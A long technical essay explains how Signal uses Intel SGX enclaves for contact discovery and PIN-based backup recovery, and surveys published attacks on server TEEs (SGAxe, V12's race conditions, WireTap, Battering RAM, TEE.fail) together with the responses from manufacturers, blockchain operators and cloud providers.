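Intel's removal of SGX from PCs did not affect the encrypted messenger Signal, which runs its enclaves on servers. Film companies had used SGX to protect their data on customers' computers, whereas Signal uses it to protect users' data on the server. The user's phone checks the enclave's quote. The enclaves are used to find which of a user's contacts have the app, and to store a secret that lets people recover data with a short PIN. In both cases, users need protection from whoever controls the servers, whether that is Signal's own staff, a hacker who has broken in, or a government that orders Signal to change its software.

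### Why hashing does not hide phone numbers

Contact discovery shows users of a messaging app which of their friends already use it, by comparing the phone's address book with the list of registered users. If the phone simply uploads the address book, the operator learns who knows whom, which can be as sensitive as the messages.

Signal's phones originally sent a shortened SHA-256 hash of each number. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, but there are so few phone numbers that anyone can hash them all and look for matches. Ten-digit American numbers allow at most 10¹⁰ combinations, and a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second gets through them in ten seconds. moxie0 (2017), in *Technology preview*, the post that announced Signal's first enclave, acknowledged this weakness and said that usernames and email addresses have it too. (Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, posted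 as moxie0.)

Users therefore had to trust, without any way to check, that Signal's server was running the published code, which kept no record of their contacts.

### The 2017 design

With the enclave, contact discovery works as follows.

1. The phone opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, so the server's operating system can only pass the traffic along.
2. The phone checks the enclave's quote and compares the measurement with that of the published code.
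3. The phone sends its contacts through the encrypted connection.
4. The server collects requests from many phones and passes them to the enclave as a batch.
5. The enclave decrypts the contacts and looks for them in the list of registered users.
6. It encrypts each phone's matches, and the server sends them back.

Trail of Bits' *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* (2024) points out that Signal ties the quote to the connection by putting a hash of the connection's opening exchange into the quote. Signal also made the enclave's build reproducible, so anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same measurement and can confirm which code the phones accept.

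The lookup in step 5 was the hardest part to design. SGX encrypts an enclave's memory but does not hide which addresses the enclave uses. Suppose the list of registered users is in a hash table, where each phone number determines its own position. The server's operator can look up phone numbers he chooses and note where the enclave reads. When the enclave later reads the same place for someone else, the operator knows which number that person has in her address book. The list also did not fit in the 128 MB of protected memory, since a billion numbers of eight bytes each take up 8 GB.

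Signal solved this by reversing the search. The enclave puts the batch's contacts into a small hash table, then checks every registered user against it. It reads the whole list of users from beginning to end every time, whatever the contacts are.

The enclave must also hide how it fills the small table. An ordinary program would write each contact to a single position, and the operator could see which positions it had filled. Signal's enclave instead goes through every position and writes to it once for each contact in the batch, storing the contact if it belongs there and making a dummy write if it doesn't. For 1,200 contacts and a table with 200 positions, this takes 240,000 writes instead of 1,200. The enclave also writes a result after each comparison, whether or not it found a match.

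moxie0 considered two ways of watching the enclave. The operating system can force an interruption at each memory access and learn the address to within 4 KB. Someone who attaches a probe to the memory bus can see which individual cache line the enclave uses, a much smaller unit. The design was meant to hide the contacts from both. It still leaked a little, because each position could hold only twelve contacts. If thirteen registered users belonged in the same position, the operator knew that the batch did not contain all thirteen.

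The enclave does not restrict who can look up numbers. Anyone with the app can fill an address book with invented numbers and find out which are registered. Hagen, Weinert and colleagues studied WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram in *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers* and found that attackers could still do this on a large scale. To prevent it, a service has to limit how many numbers each account can look up.

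### Faster lookups with oblivious memory

Reading the entire list for each batch was slow and expensive. Signal's plans to add usernames and a way to hide phone numbers would make this worse, because they required a larger database. In August 2022, *Technology Deep Dive* (gconnell, 2022) announced that Signal had replaced the scan with oblivious RAM (ORAM), a layer between a program and its memory that hides which data the program is using.

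Signal chose Path ORAM, which stores data in blocks arranged in a binary tree. Each block is assigned a random leaf and can be anywhere on the path from the root to that leaf. To read a block, the enclave does the following:

1. It finds out which leaf the block currently has.
2. It copies all the blocks on the path to that leaf into a small buffer, the stash.
3. It reads through the whole stash to find the block it needs.
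4. It gives the block a new random leaf.
5. It writes the blocks back along the same path, placing each one where it also lies on the path to its own leaf. Blocks that don't fit stay in the stash for now.

An observer sees the enclave read and rewrite a random path. The enclave uses a new path the next time someone looks up the same number, so the operator cannot look up a number and then watch for the same pattern.

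gconnell's post gives an example with a billion users, in which each block contains one contact and each node of the tree one block. The tree then has about 30 levels. Reading a block takes 30 reads and 30 writes, and a binary search for a number needs about 30 blocks. That makes 30 × (30 + 30) = 1,800 memory accesses, compared with a billion for a scan. A footnote says this oversimplifies the comparison, because working out where to put the blocks takes considerable effort, but that the gain is still dramatic.

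The comparison also assumes a single lookup, whereas the older service shared each scan among many. If a batch contained 10,000 contacts, the scan took 100,000 reads per contact, about 56 times as many as Path ORAM. At roughly 556,000 contacts per batch, the two would take the same number of reads. But larger batches make users wait longer, and gconnell valued ORAM partly because programmers could write simpler code on top of it.

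### A short PIN and a limited number of guesses

Signal avoids keeping readable user data on its servers, so people who lost their phones could also lose their contacts and settings. An encrypted backup solves this only if the user can recover the key without the phone. *Technology Preview for secure value recovery* (jlund, 2019) described Signal's plan to let people recover the key with a PIN.

The phone computes the backup key in several steps. These use Argon2, a deliberately slow hash function, and HMAC, a hash function that takes a key.

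- s = Argon2(PIN)
- a = HMAC(s, "Auth Key")
- c₁ = HMAC(s, "Master Key Encryption")
- c₂ = 256 random bits
- master key = HMAC(c₁, c₂)

A new phone can recompute *a* and c₁ from the PIN, but not c₂. The enclave therefore stores c₂ with *a* and releases c₂ to anyone who presents the correct *a*. It stops answering when the number of failed attempts reaches a limit.

If the limit is five guesses, an attacker has a 5 in 10,000 chance of guessing a randomly chosen four-digit PIN. The chance is higher in practice because many people choose common PINs. An attacker who gets *a* and c₂ out of the enclave can make unlimited guesses, computing *a* for each possible PIN on his own computers until he finds the one that matches. The table shows how long it would take to try every possible PIN at one second per guess. On average he would need half that time.

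| User's secret | Possibilities | One computer | 100 computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit PIN | 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 100 seconds |
| Six-digit PIN | 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 2.8 hours |
| Twelve random words | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10³¹ years | About 10²⁹ years |

Users with a four-digit PIN depend almost entirely on the enclave for protection, while a long random passphrase is secure without it. Slowing down Argon2 further would not help users with short PINs much, because the user's phone also has to compute it.

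The counter needs protection too. If the enclave kept it on disk, an operator could copy the disk, use up the guesses, restore the copy and start again. Signal therefore keeps the data only in the enclave's memory. A power failure would erase the data, so enclaves in several data centres hold copies.

These copies could also let an operator get around the limit on PIN guesses. jlund gives the example of an operator who starts 1,000 copies, cuts them off from one another and makes ten guesses on each, which is enough to try all 10,000 four-digit PINs. To prevent this, Signal used a protocol called Raft, which makes the enclaves agree on each change to the counter. An enclave joins the group only after the others have checked its quote and measurement, as a phone would.

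### What a stolen attestation key would do to Signal

The 2020 SGAxe paper described an attack that extracted an attestation key from a fully patched machine. Van Schaik and colleagues pointed out that, with such a key, a malicious Signal server could run a program that recorded users' contacts and still present a valid quote for the honest enclave. The careful lookup procedure would not protect those contacts, because phones would be sending them straight to the attacker.

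PIN recovery was vulnerable in two ways. An attacker who could read the enclave's memory would get c₂ and could then guess the PIN without limit. An attacker with an attestation key could also add a fake enclave to the group, and the genuine ones would trust it. Raft tolerates crashes but not false messages, and Van Schaik and colleagues cite earlier work showing that one dishonest member can make itself the group's leader. The leader handles all communication with phones, so a fake leader could change the stored values or give users a false c₂. A user who received a false c₂ would compute the wrong key and be unable to open her backup.

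The cryptographer Matthew Green raised the same concern about copying in a July 2020 post on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. He argued that an attacker who extracted an attestation key from any SGX processor and also gained control of Signal's systems could have the whole database copied to a simulated enclave. The attacker could buy a computer, extract its key at home and use it against Signal's servers later.

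Secret Network let anyone register a machine, but someone attacking Signal would first have to break into its systems or get help from an insider. This makes an attack less likely, but intruders and insiders are the people the enclave is meant to keep out. Neither Green nor the SGAxe researchers attacked Signal's servers.

Green also disliked how Signal introduced the PIN. The app repeatedly reminded users to set one, then blocked them until they did, without clearly explaining that setting it would start a backup. Many people he spoke to thought the PIN protected their phone or their account. Such pressure probably leads people to choose weak PINs. Green entered the simplest one the app accepted, and he suspected that others had reused their phone's passcode.

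### Signal's answers

Signal expected hardware flaws and relied partly on Intel's patches. According to jlund, phones would reject a server that lacked the latest microcode or had hyper-threading switched on. This check protects users only once attestation enforces the patch, often months after disclosure. Green said that for two years he had always known researchers who knew of at least one serious SGX flaw that Intel had not yet patched.

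Signal also modified the recovery enclave itself, using an automated tool to insert a barrier against speculative execution before every conditional branch. This slowed the program considerably, but jlund considered correctness more important. According to the SGAxe paper, Signal chose to accept Intel's "software hardening needed" status. But the barriers could not have stopped SGAxe, because it can read an enclave's memory while the enclave is idle.

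In response to complaints about PINs, Signal added an option to disable them. Green says disabling them has essentially the same effect as choosing a long random passphrase and forgetting it. He welcomed the option but still thought Signal should have asked for consent first. Marlinspike had argued that the backup contained only contact lists, which competing apps already stored in readable form. Green replied that nobody would build such a complex system just for contact lists, and he expected Signal to use it for messages eventually.

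A more fundamental remedy is to stop relying on a single manufacturer. In 2019 jlund wrote that Signal wanted to divide the recovery secret among different kinds of hardware and, later, different organisations. Dividing c₂ is easy with secret sharing, a standard method that requires a minimum number of shares to reconstruct the secret. But if every server also stored the same *a*, an attacker who broke into one server could use *a* to test PINs. jlund proposed that each server instead help compute *a* with its own secret key, without seeing the PIN or the result. The phone would then combine the servers' answers.

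If an attacker had to break three kinds of hardware to get the recovery secret, and each had an independent 10% chance of being broken, the chance of the secret being exposed would fall from 10% to 0.1%. The real benefit would be smaller, because the same programming error could affect all three and Signal might still operate all the servers. jlund described this as a long-term aim, and in August 2022 gconnell still named only Intel's SGX as the enclave technology on Signal's servers.

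This approach also suits PIN recovery better than contact discovery. A server can store a share of a secret without being able to read the whole secret. In Signal's contact discovery, an enclave has to compare the actual phone numbers, so breaking one enclave is enough to expose them.

### Faults in attested code

The criticisms of 2020 were mostly about Intel's hardware, but in August 2026 the security firm V12 disclosed two critical flaws in Signal's own contact discovery code. CyberInsider describes the findings, and Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) listed Signal's contact discovery among its headline topics on August 28.

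Both flaws were race conditions, errors that occur when parts of a program run at the same time and the result depends on their timing. The enclave divides its database into sections and has a separate thread search each one. It did not prevent the server from starting two threads on the same section. A hostile operator could use this to make the enclave write to memory it had already released and reused. By controlling the timing, V12 was able to read any part of the enclave's memory.

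The more serious flaw was in how the enclave handled its records of connected phones. It checked that a record was valid, then marked it as in use in a separate step. A hostile operator could pause the enclave between the two steps and replace the record with his own data. V12 used this flaw to run its own code inside the enclave.

V12 used each flaw to extract the private key that the enclave uses to set up encrypted connections with phones. An operator with this key could pose as the enclave and decrypt the contacts that phones send. V12's researcher, whom CyberInsider identifies as Nihal, tested the attacks on the software Signal had deployed, running it on SGX hardware that matched the Microsoft Azure machines Signal uses. There is no sign that V12 accessed Signal's own servers or users' data.

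In an ordinary server program, either error might have been hard to exploit, because an outsider has little control over when threads start and stop. Under SGX, the operating system still controls this, and the attacker controls the operating system. The enclave's programmers therefore cannot assume that the server will start only one worker, or that two consecutive steps will run uninterrupted. Signal had spent years hiding memory accesses from a hostile operator, but in these two places its code still depended on the operator's good behaviour.

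A correct quote gave no protection against V12's attacks because the flaws were in the published source code. The processor was genuine and the enclave was running exactly that code, so the measurement matched and the phone's check would have succeeded. An attacker did not need to steal Intel's attestation key or forge anything.

Researchers can use Signal's published code and reproducible build to look for errors in what the phones accept, but an attacker may find an error first.

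Signal fixed both flaws. The enclave now enforces one worker per section, and it checks and marks a phone's record in a single step that the operator cannot interrupt. CyberInsider reports that users did not have to act because Signal made the changes on its servers.

That is reassuring if Signal is honest, but the enclave is supposed to protect users even if it isn't. Phones therefore have to accept the corrected enclave's new measurement and stop accepting the old one. If a phone still accepted the old measurement, a hostile operator could restart the vulnerable version even after the servers were fixed, and the phone would trust it.

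### What Signal still protected

V12's attacks threatened the privacy of address books but not the contents of messages. Signal encrypts messages on the sender's phone, decrypts them on the recipient's, and gives the contact discovery enclave no key to them. An operator who exploited the flaws could have learned which numbers a user had stored and, from many users' lists, worked out who knew whom.

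Signal's message encryption has since received further support. *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind used AI agents to write mathematical proofs about Signal's encryption code, and that a computer then checked the proofs. The proofs, announced on November 10, cover how one-to-one chats set up a connection and update their keys. They do not cover group chats, key generation or Signal's servers, so they would not have caught the errors V12 found. The article reports that no independent reproduction of the proofs had been found by November 14.

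The same article describes a subpoena that a US grand jury issued to Signal in October 2026. The subpoena named four phone numbers, only one of which had an account. Signal handed over the account's creation time and the date of its last connection. This is good evidence that Signal keeps few records, but we can learn little from it about the enclave, whose purpose is to protect users if someone changes the server to start collecting their contacts.

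CyberInsider reports no use of V12's flaws against Signal's users, but a theft could have gone unnoticed, as it could have on Secret Network. The main reason to doubt a theft is that an attacker would have needed control of the server.

There is firmer evidence of attacks on Signal's users by other means. In June 2026 the FBI warned that Russian intelligence hackers were tricking people into handing over the recovery key for their Signal backups (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says Russian spies now trick Signal users*). The key gives access to a user's full message history, which V12's attacks on the enclave could not have exposed. Signal's backups had grown to include messages, as Green had expected, and the attackers could get them without breaking into a server.

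## Attestations forged by people with access to the machine

An attacker would have needed control of the software on Signal's servers to exploit the errors in its enclave code. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that depend on physical access to the hardware: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a device fitted between processor and memory, to take secrets from a TEE. A cloud provider's guards may keep such devices out, but operators on a permissionless network keep their machines wherever they like, so an operator who wants to cheat already has the access these attacks require.

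### How an observer recognises encrypted data

A server TEE encrypts data on its way from the processor to memory, so someone watching the connection sees only ciphertext. On current Intel and AMD servers, however, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the encryption is deterministic because the processor mixes in the physical address but nothing that changes over time.

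The processor encrypts data *m* at address *a* as *C* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *m*), where *K* is its secret key. An observer who sees the same *C* twice at the same address knows that *m* was the same both times, even without knowing *K*.

Suppose a program in a TEE goes through patients' test results and writes each one, positive or negative, to the same block of memory. For four patients, the observer might see the ciphertexts X, X, Y, X. He can tell that the third patient's result differs from the others. If he knows that the first patient tested negative, he can work out all four results.

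The more possible values the data has, the longer the list of ciphertexts the observer must be able to interpret. Intel describes WireTap as building such a dictionary for data with few possible values. A long random key has too many possible values to list, but software calculates with it a few bits at a time, and the intermediate results can have few enough values to recognise. In *Poster: TEE.fail*, a summary for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report that they recovered an Intel signing key by observing a single signature.

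The usual defences against side channels do not hide repeated values. Signal's contact discovery hides which memory addresses the enclave uses, and cryptographers write "constant-time" code, whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on secrets. Chuang and colleagues ran the constant-time code in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor. The code worked as intended, but they still extracted signing keys from the encrypted values.

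Lee, Jung and colleagues had already monitored the memory bus in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020). They read the memory addresses, which SGX does not encrypt, and used them to work out an enclave's access patterns. According to Chuang and colleagues, earlier work put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Chuang's team built one for under $1,000 with secondhand equipment, and they think a hobbyist could too.

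### What Intel gained from the weaker encryption

SGX on PCs did not have this weakness. *SecScale* (2024), a paper on TEE designs for servers, explains that the PC version kept counters for the protected memory and used them in the encryption, so each write was in effect encrypted with a new key. In the notation above, C = E(K, a, n, m), where *n* increases with each write, so the four test results would have produced four different ciphertexts.

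The tree that Intel later dropped from its servers kept an attacker from resetting these counters to earlier values. According to *SecScale*, PCs had only 128 or 256 MB of protected memory because the tree grew larger and took longer to check as that memory increased. The counters and other bookkeeping took up 32 MB of the 128 MB. At the same proportion, a server with 512 GB of protected memory would lose 128 GB to bookkeeping.

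The number of levels in the tree grows more slowly than its size. If the processor protects memory in 64-byte blocks and each node of the tree covers eight nodes or blocks below it, 128 MB contains 2²¹ blocks and needs seven levels, since 8⁷ = 2²¹. 512 GB contains 2³³ blocks and needs eleven. A processor can save time by keeping part of the tree in its cache, but a much smaller share of the larger tree would fit.

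Intel replaced this design for its third-generation Xeon Scalable servers. In a support article, Intel says that the old encryption engine used a tree that "doesn't expand easily", and that the new method allows 512 GB of enclave memory per processor, or 1 TB on a two-processor server. Chuang and colleagues compare that terabyte with 512 MB under the earlier design, which is about 2,000 times smaller.

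This trade-off was reasonable for a cloud provider, because its customers could run programs too large for the old enclaves, and its guards and locks kept strangers away from the memory modules. But networks of anonymous operators use the same processors without that physical security.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

WireTap and TEE.fail come from overlapping teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM.

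| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of server memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| TEEs attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| What the device does | Reads the encrypted traffic | Redirects memory accesses | Reads the encrypted traffic |
| Access needed | Physical access to the server | Physical access to the server | Physical access and control of the operating system |
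| Main result | An SGX attestation key, and with it forged quotes | Power to read and change SGX-protected memory | Forged SGX and TDX quotes; keys taken from programs under SEV-SNP |

The prices exclude the server, which a dishonest operator already owns. KU Leuven says that "limited physical access to a server's motherboard" is enough for Battering RAM. The attack bypasses the software fixes that Intel and AMD issued for BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the same team. SecurityWeek reports that the team published everything needed to build the device and confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the vulnerability.

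*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review on an Ethereum research forum by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the WireTap attack takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15, though accounts of TEE.fail's duration differ. An operator with the server at home doesn't need to hurry, but the difference between minutes and hours could matter to a technician in a guarded data centre.

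TEE.fail went further up Intel's chain of signatures than WireTap. Chuang and colleagues stole the key of the Intel enclave that certifies attestation keys under DCAP. They could then certify attestation keys of their own, which had never been inside a quoting enclave, and use them to sign quotes for both SGX and TDX. The machine had Intel's best status, "up to date", and the researchers believe this was the first complete theft of its kind from a TDX machine with that status.

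The TEE.fail researchers forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements to show what the key could do. Intel's verification still gave it the highest trust level, according to the *Physical integrity* review. A careful relying party would have rejected the quote because its measurements matched no known program, but a real attacker would have copied the measurements of a legitimate program.

The AMD result is narrower. Sakurai points out that Intel's attestation keys are in main memory, where an interposer can reach them. On AMD's processors, Chuang and colleagues took keys belonging to a program inside a virtual machine, but they do not report taking the key the processor uses to sign attestation reports. Taking the program's keys breaks its confidentiality but does not let the attacker forge AMD attestations.

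AMD had already tried to stop attackers from comparing ciphertexts. Its Zen 5 server processors have a feature called Ciphertext Hiding, which prevents a hostile hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. The feature works inside the processor, so it does not stop someone from reading the ciphertext on its way to the memory module.

### Forged quotes on blockchain networks

The WireTap researchers tried their attack on four networks: Secret, Phala, Crust and Integritee. On Secret's test network, they registered a node with a forged quote and received the consensus seed in a program outside any enclave. The quote used in the 2022 extraction, by contrast, was accurate.

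The researchers decrypted contract data stored on Phala, another network with private smart contracts. They also produced false proofs of storage on Crust, a storage network whose operators use SGX to prove that they are keeping customers' files. An operator who did this could claim to hold deleted files, and a customer might find out only when asking for one back.

Crust's case differs from the other two because the fraud works without any secret leaking. The network uses the quote only as evidence that an operator did what he said. Encrypting the files or giving each customer a separate key would not help, because the false claim is about whether the files are there.

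TEE.fail examined services built on TDX, including BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions. Whoever assembles a block sees trades before they take effect and can profit by placing their own orders first, which is known as front-running. BuilderNet does this work inside TDX so that operators cannot see the trades. Chuang and colleagues say it processes millions of dollars in value each month. On a laboratory instance, they showed that a malicious operator could extract configuration secrets and front-run users undetected.

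Other projects were exposed through a supplier. Automata offers programs that check DCAP quotes on a blockchain, and the *Physical integrity* review counts deployments on 11 live networks. The TEE.fail researchers got Automata's checker to accept a forged quote on a test network. The quote passed because its signature and certificates were valid, not because of an error in the checker. Their paper says that ElizaOS, Espresso and Puffer's UniFi rely on this checker and would lose its guarantees. Whether a project was at risk depends on what else it required of an operator, and according to the review, several had added other controls, such as lists of approved network addresses.

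These attacks were demonstrations by researchers, so they do not show how many operators had tried the same thing. Intel had described the limits of its server encryption in 2021, four years before anyone published a cheap way to exploit them.

### An Nvidia attestation from somebody else's computer

The test closest to AI involved dstack, Phala's toolkit for running existing applications in TDX with few changes to their code. Some of these applications also use an Nvidia GPU in confidential mode, so a customer checks both the GPU's report and the virtual machine's quote.

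Chuang and colleagues forged the TDX quote, ran the application without any TEE protection and presented a GPU attestation from a different computer, all without having to break an Nvidia chip. Both the quote and the attestation were cryptographically valid, and the customer had no sign that the attested GPU was in another computer and played no part in the work.

The attack succeeds because the GPU's report identifies neither the program nor the computer using the chip. The customer relies on the confidential virtual machine to check the GPU and connect only to the one it checked. Once an attacker can impersonate the virtual machine, nothing ties the GPU's report to the workload, however secure the GPU itself is.

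The researchers demonstrated this with two dstack applications. One hosted Jupyter notebooks, which programmers use for data analysis and machine learning, and the other was a front end for a large language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running unprotected. The operator could read any prompt entered in the second application, even though its users would have had good reason to believe he could not.

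Newer GPUs would not have prevented this. A relying party would need other evidence that a given GPU and processor are in the same machine, or would have to trust the operator on that.

### Secret's master key without a forged quote

The 2026 poster also describes a second way of getting Secret Network's master key. Chuang and colleagues used the interposer on the Secret enclave itself to extract the node's own private key, though they could have used a stolen Intel key to register a false node, as in the WireTap test. With that private key they obtained the master key, presumably by decrypting the copy that the network had sent to the node when it joined.

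This route needs no forged quote, because a node's owner can take the key after a genuine processor running the correct program has passed attestation. Chuang and colleagues conclude that securing Intel's signing enclaves would not be enough to stop bus attacks.

If Intel moved its attestation keys out of main memory in a future processor, Crust's operators could no longer forge proofs in this way. Secret would benefit much less, because every admitted operator would still have the master key in memory that an interposer can observe. A network that shares one secret among all its nodes has to trust every operator with physical access, however good its attestation is.

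The attack was cheap compared with what the key protected. Chuang and colleagues used equipment that cost less than $1,000, and they put the market value of Secret's tokens at $57 million. They cite the network's own 2025 "graypaper" as an example of the argument that physical attacks need expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory.

### What Intel and AMD exclude

Both manufacturers replied that their products are not meant to withstand these attacks. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, and refers to a table in its technical paper on SEV-SNP that lists physical attacks as out of scope. Intel said that TEE.fail did not change the position it had taken on the two earlier attacks.

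That position goes back to *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025), first published in 2021, in which Intel describes how it extended SGX to servers with several processors. Intel says it made clear there that when an attacker has physical access, the encryption offers limited confidentiality and no protection against altered or replayed data. It therefore does not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws.

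This reply fairly describes what the companies had promised. They had published the exclusion years earlier, and no microcode update can change the encryption engine. Chuang and colleagues accept that server TEEs leave physical security to the operator, but they object that many applications adopted TEEs precisely so that users would not have to trust the operator.

But the reply is of little use to a relying party. Intel eventually patched ÆPIC Leak, and attestation began to distinguish patched machines from unpatched ones. There is no patch against interposers for a relying party to require. A machine with an interposer attached gets the same "up to date" status as one in a guarded data centre, and the quote does not show whether the machine is physically protected, which is what Intel says users' security depends on.

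Intel advises relying parties to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected, and says owners can show which machines they control by identifying those machines' certificates. Custody endorsements use the same idea: an operator signs a statement that a particular processor is on its premises. The advice is sound, but following it requires someone to decide which owners to believe, and a permissionless network has no one to do that.

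Intel also offers a technical measure against Battering RAM. Fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors have a mode that stores a short check value with each block of memory so the processor can detect tampering. Intel says this can add protection against attacks that redirect memory accesses. WireTap and TEE.fail only read memory, so the check cannot detect them. Chuang and colleagues carried out TEE.fail on fifth-generation Xeons, which support the mode.

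### How the operators replied

Flashbots, the company behind BuilderNet, said that the attacks did not apply to BuilderNet or its other products and that it did not need to change anything. It pointed out that the researchers had used a non-production instance in a laboratory. Production BuilderNet does not let operators run the machines on their own premises, a rule Flashbots says it imposed to avoid such attacks.

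This answers the finding about a dishonest operator, because BuilderNet's operators don't have physical access to their servers, as the researchers' attacker did. It also means that BuilderNet's users depend on the cloud provider to keep everyone else away from the servers, including its own technicians. Flashbots openly accepts this dependence in its *T-time attack analysis*, a response to an unrelated attack that requires full control of the host. The company says there that it trusts its cloud providers not to do anything malicious with the hypervisor, although SGX and TDX were supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

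In the same analysis, Flashbots said it would audit its code to make sure that sensitive parts run in constant time. Constant-time code helps against timing attacks, but it would not stop an interposer, as the OpenSSL result on AMD showed.

Secret Network, by contrast, tightened its admission rules. It created a list of trusted nodes and limited automatic entry to machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A stranger with a forged quote can no longer join, and fewer people have physical access to a node that holds the seed. The new rules do not protect against operators who joined before October 2025 and may have copied the seed, and the operators on the list still have to be trustworthy.

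In 2022 Phala published a post, which Chuang and colleagues cite, arguing that the SGX flaws of the time would not affect it. After the 2025 attacks, Phala became one of the platforms behind Proof of Cloud, a scheme in which people confirm that a particular processor is in a provider's custody. The scheme addresses the right problem because it gives customers evidence of where a machine is. How much protection it offers depends on the people who do the confirming, and the *Physical integrity* review describes the scheme as being at an early stage.

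The same review found that every network that published a response either already had restrictions on who could operate a node or added them. The WireTap paper had recommended that networks require permission beyond a valid quote before trusting a node. The review's author, who works for a company that uses TEEs, says the criticism applies to that company's systems too.

Of these replies, the operators' help users more than the manufacturers', because they change who can get near the hardware. In making that change, every operator gives up, at least partly, the claim that anyone can take part and nobody has to be trusted. Automata is in a different position because it sells the check itself, and the review urges it to also check who has custody of the hardware.

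### Attacks and repairs in 2026

In May 2026 another attack reached the part of AMD's attestation that TEE.fail had not. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract the secret seed for the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. A flaw in how the chip decrypts firmware let them run their own code on AMD's security coprocessor, and weak access controls then exposed the seed.

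A thief with this seed could presumably sign reports that show a fully updated machine, as the paper's title implies. The manufacturers' standard reply does not cover this attack, which involves no physical access. Moving to a guarded data centre does not protect operators either, since locks and cameras do not stop an administrator from running software. However, the attack concerns one older generation of processors, which a relying party can refuse to accept, whereas the bus attacks, according to Chuang and colleagues, affect nearly every server TEE on the market.

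No hardware fix for those attacks had appeared by September 2026. Sakurai wrote that month that waiting for one was unrealistic. He explained that a fix would require changes to the processor's encryption engine, and that the PC version of SGX, which had resisted such attacks, had been discontinued partly for performance reasons. Arm's competing design for confidential virtual machines, CCA, was not yet available in production hardware, so Sakurai could test his software on it only in an emulator.

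A manufacturer could stop the passive attacks without bringing back the whole tree, by keeping a counter for each block of memory and including it in the encryption. Repeated values would then look different each time, which would defeat WireTap and TEE.fail. If the counter took 8 bytes for every 64 bytes of data, 1 TB of protected memory would need another 128 GB for counters, and the processor would often have to read a counter before it could decrypt a block. An attacker who could alter the memory might still restore an old counter together with the old data, so counters would not fully protect against attacks like Battering RAM.

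Chuang and colleagues say that combining large memories with the earlier guarantees needs more research, and they expect bus attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Better encryption in new processors would not fix the old ones, so a network that wanted to rely on it would have to reject quotes from every earlier generation, including those from operators who had only recently bought their servers.

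## Services that depend on who holds the servers

A memory interposer is of little use to someone who cannot get near the server. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google protects its data centres with armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. An outsider with the TEE.fail equipment would have to get past all of these and attach a device to a running machine without anyone noticing. For a service in such a building, physical security supplies the protection against physical attack that Intel and AMD leave out of their chips. But the service's users need a way to confirm that the servers are in that building.

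### Why a quote does not show where a processor is

The certificate behind an Intel quote contains a Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), a number unique to the processor. Intel can confirm that it made the processor, but it sells the same models to Google, small hosting companies and private buyers, and nothing in the chip records where the buyer installed it. The *Physical integrity* review gives the example that Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines, so anyone can run it on a TDX server in a basement and produce a quote that would look just like one from Google's data centre.

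A company that rents a server from Google knows where the server is, because it has a contract and an account with Google, but the company's own customers don't know. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a genomics firm that processes confidential data on a reputable cloud platform, but whose customers cannot confirm which platform it uses. The firm could instead serve them from a machine in its own office, attach an interposer to it, and still present a valid attestation quote.

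### What Google, Microsoft and Amazon vouch for

Until recently, Google did not sign anything that tied a TDX quote to its premises. The *Physical integrity* review criticised this and reported that Google might add such a link by the end of June 2026. Google's customer guide, *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, now describes one.

1. The customer's tool checks the quote against Intel's certificates and confirms that it contains a fresh nonce.
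2. The tool reads the PPID from the certificate and looks it up in a registry of host machines that Google publishes. The record gives the machine's location and the date when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates.
3. The tool hashes the virtual machine's project number, zone and instance ID, and compares the result with a field in the quote that Google fills in.

The registry lookup is the step that ties the quote to Google. If someone forges a quote with a key stolen from a server at home, the certificate shows that server's PPID, which Google has no reason to list in its registry. The instance ID field would not help on its own, because whoever runs the host machine can set it to any value.

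The record is fairly weak evidence of location. Google's example gives only the region, "us-central1", and a date in February 2026, so it shows where Google had the machine at that time. The guide also shows no signature on the record. A customer can trust the record because she downloaded it from Google, but a saved copy would prove little to anyone else.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip that records hashes of the software a computer loads and signs the record. Microsoft's Azure uses a virtual TPM, which does the same job in software. Microsoft certifies the virtual TPM's signing key, in effect vouching that the machine is running in Azure. The virtual TPM is part of the paravisor, a layer of Microsoft software that runs beneath the customer's operating system inside the confidential virtual machine. The hardware's measurement therefore covers the paravisor but not the customer's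 operating system. Microsoft has published the paravisor's source code, but the *Physical integrity* review says outsiders cannot confirm that the running version matches it.

Azure's signature does not rule out physical attacks either. Flashbots notes that the TEE.fail paper mentions forging Azure's TPM quotes, but says forged quotes would not get an attacker into BuilderNet, which also checks network addresses against an approved list.

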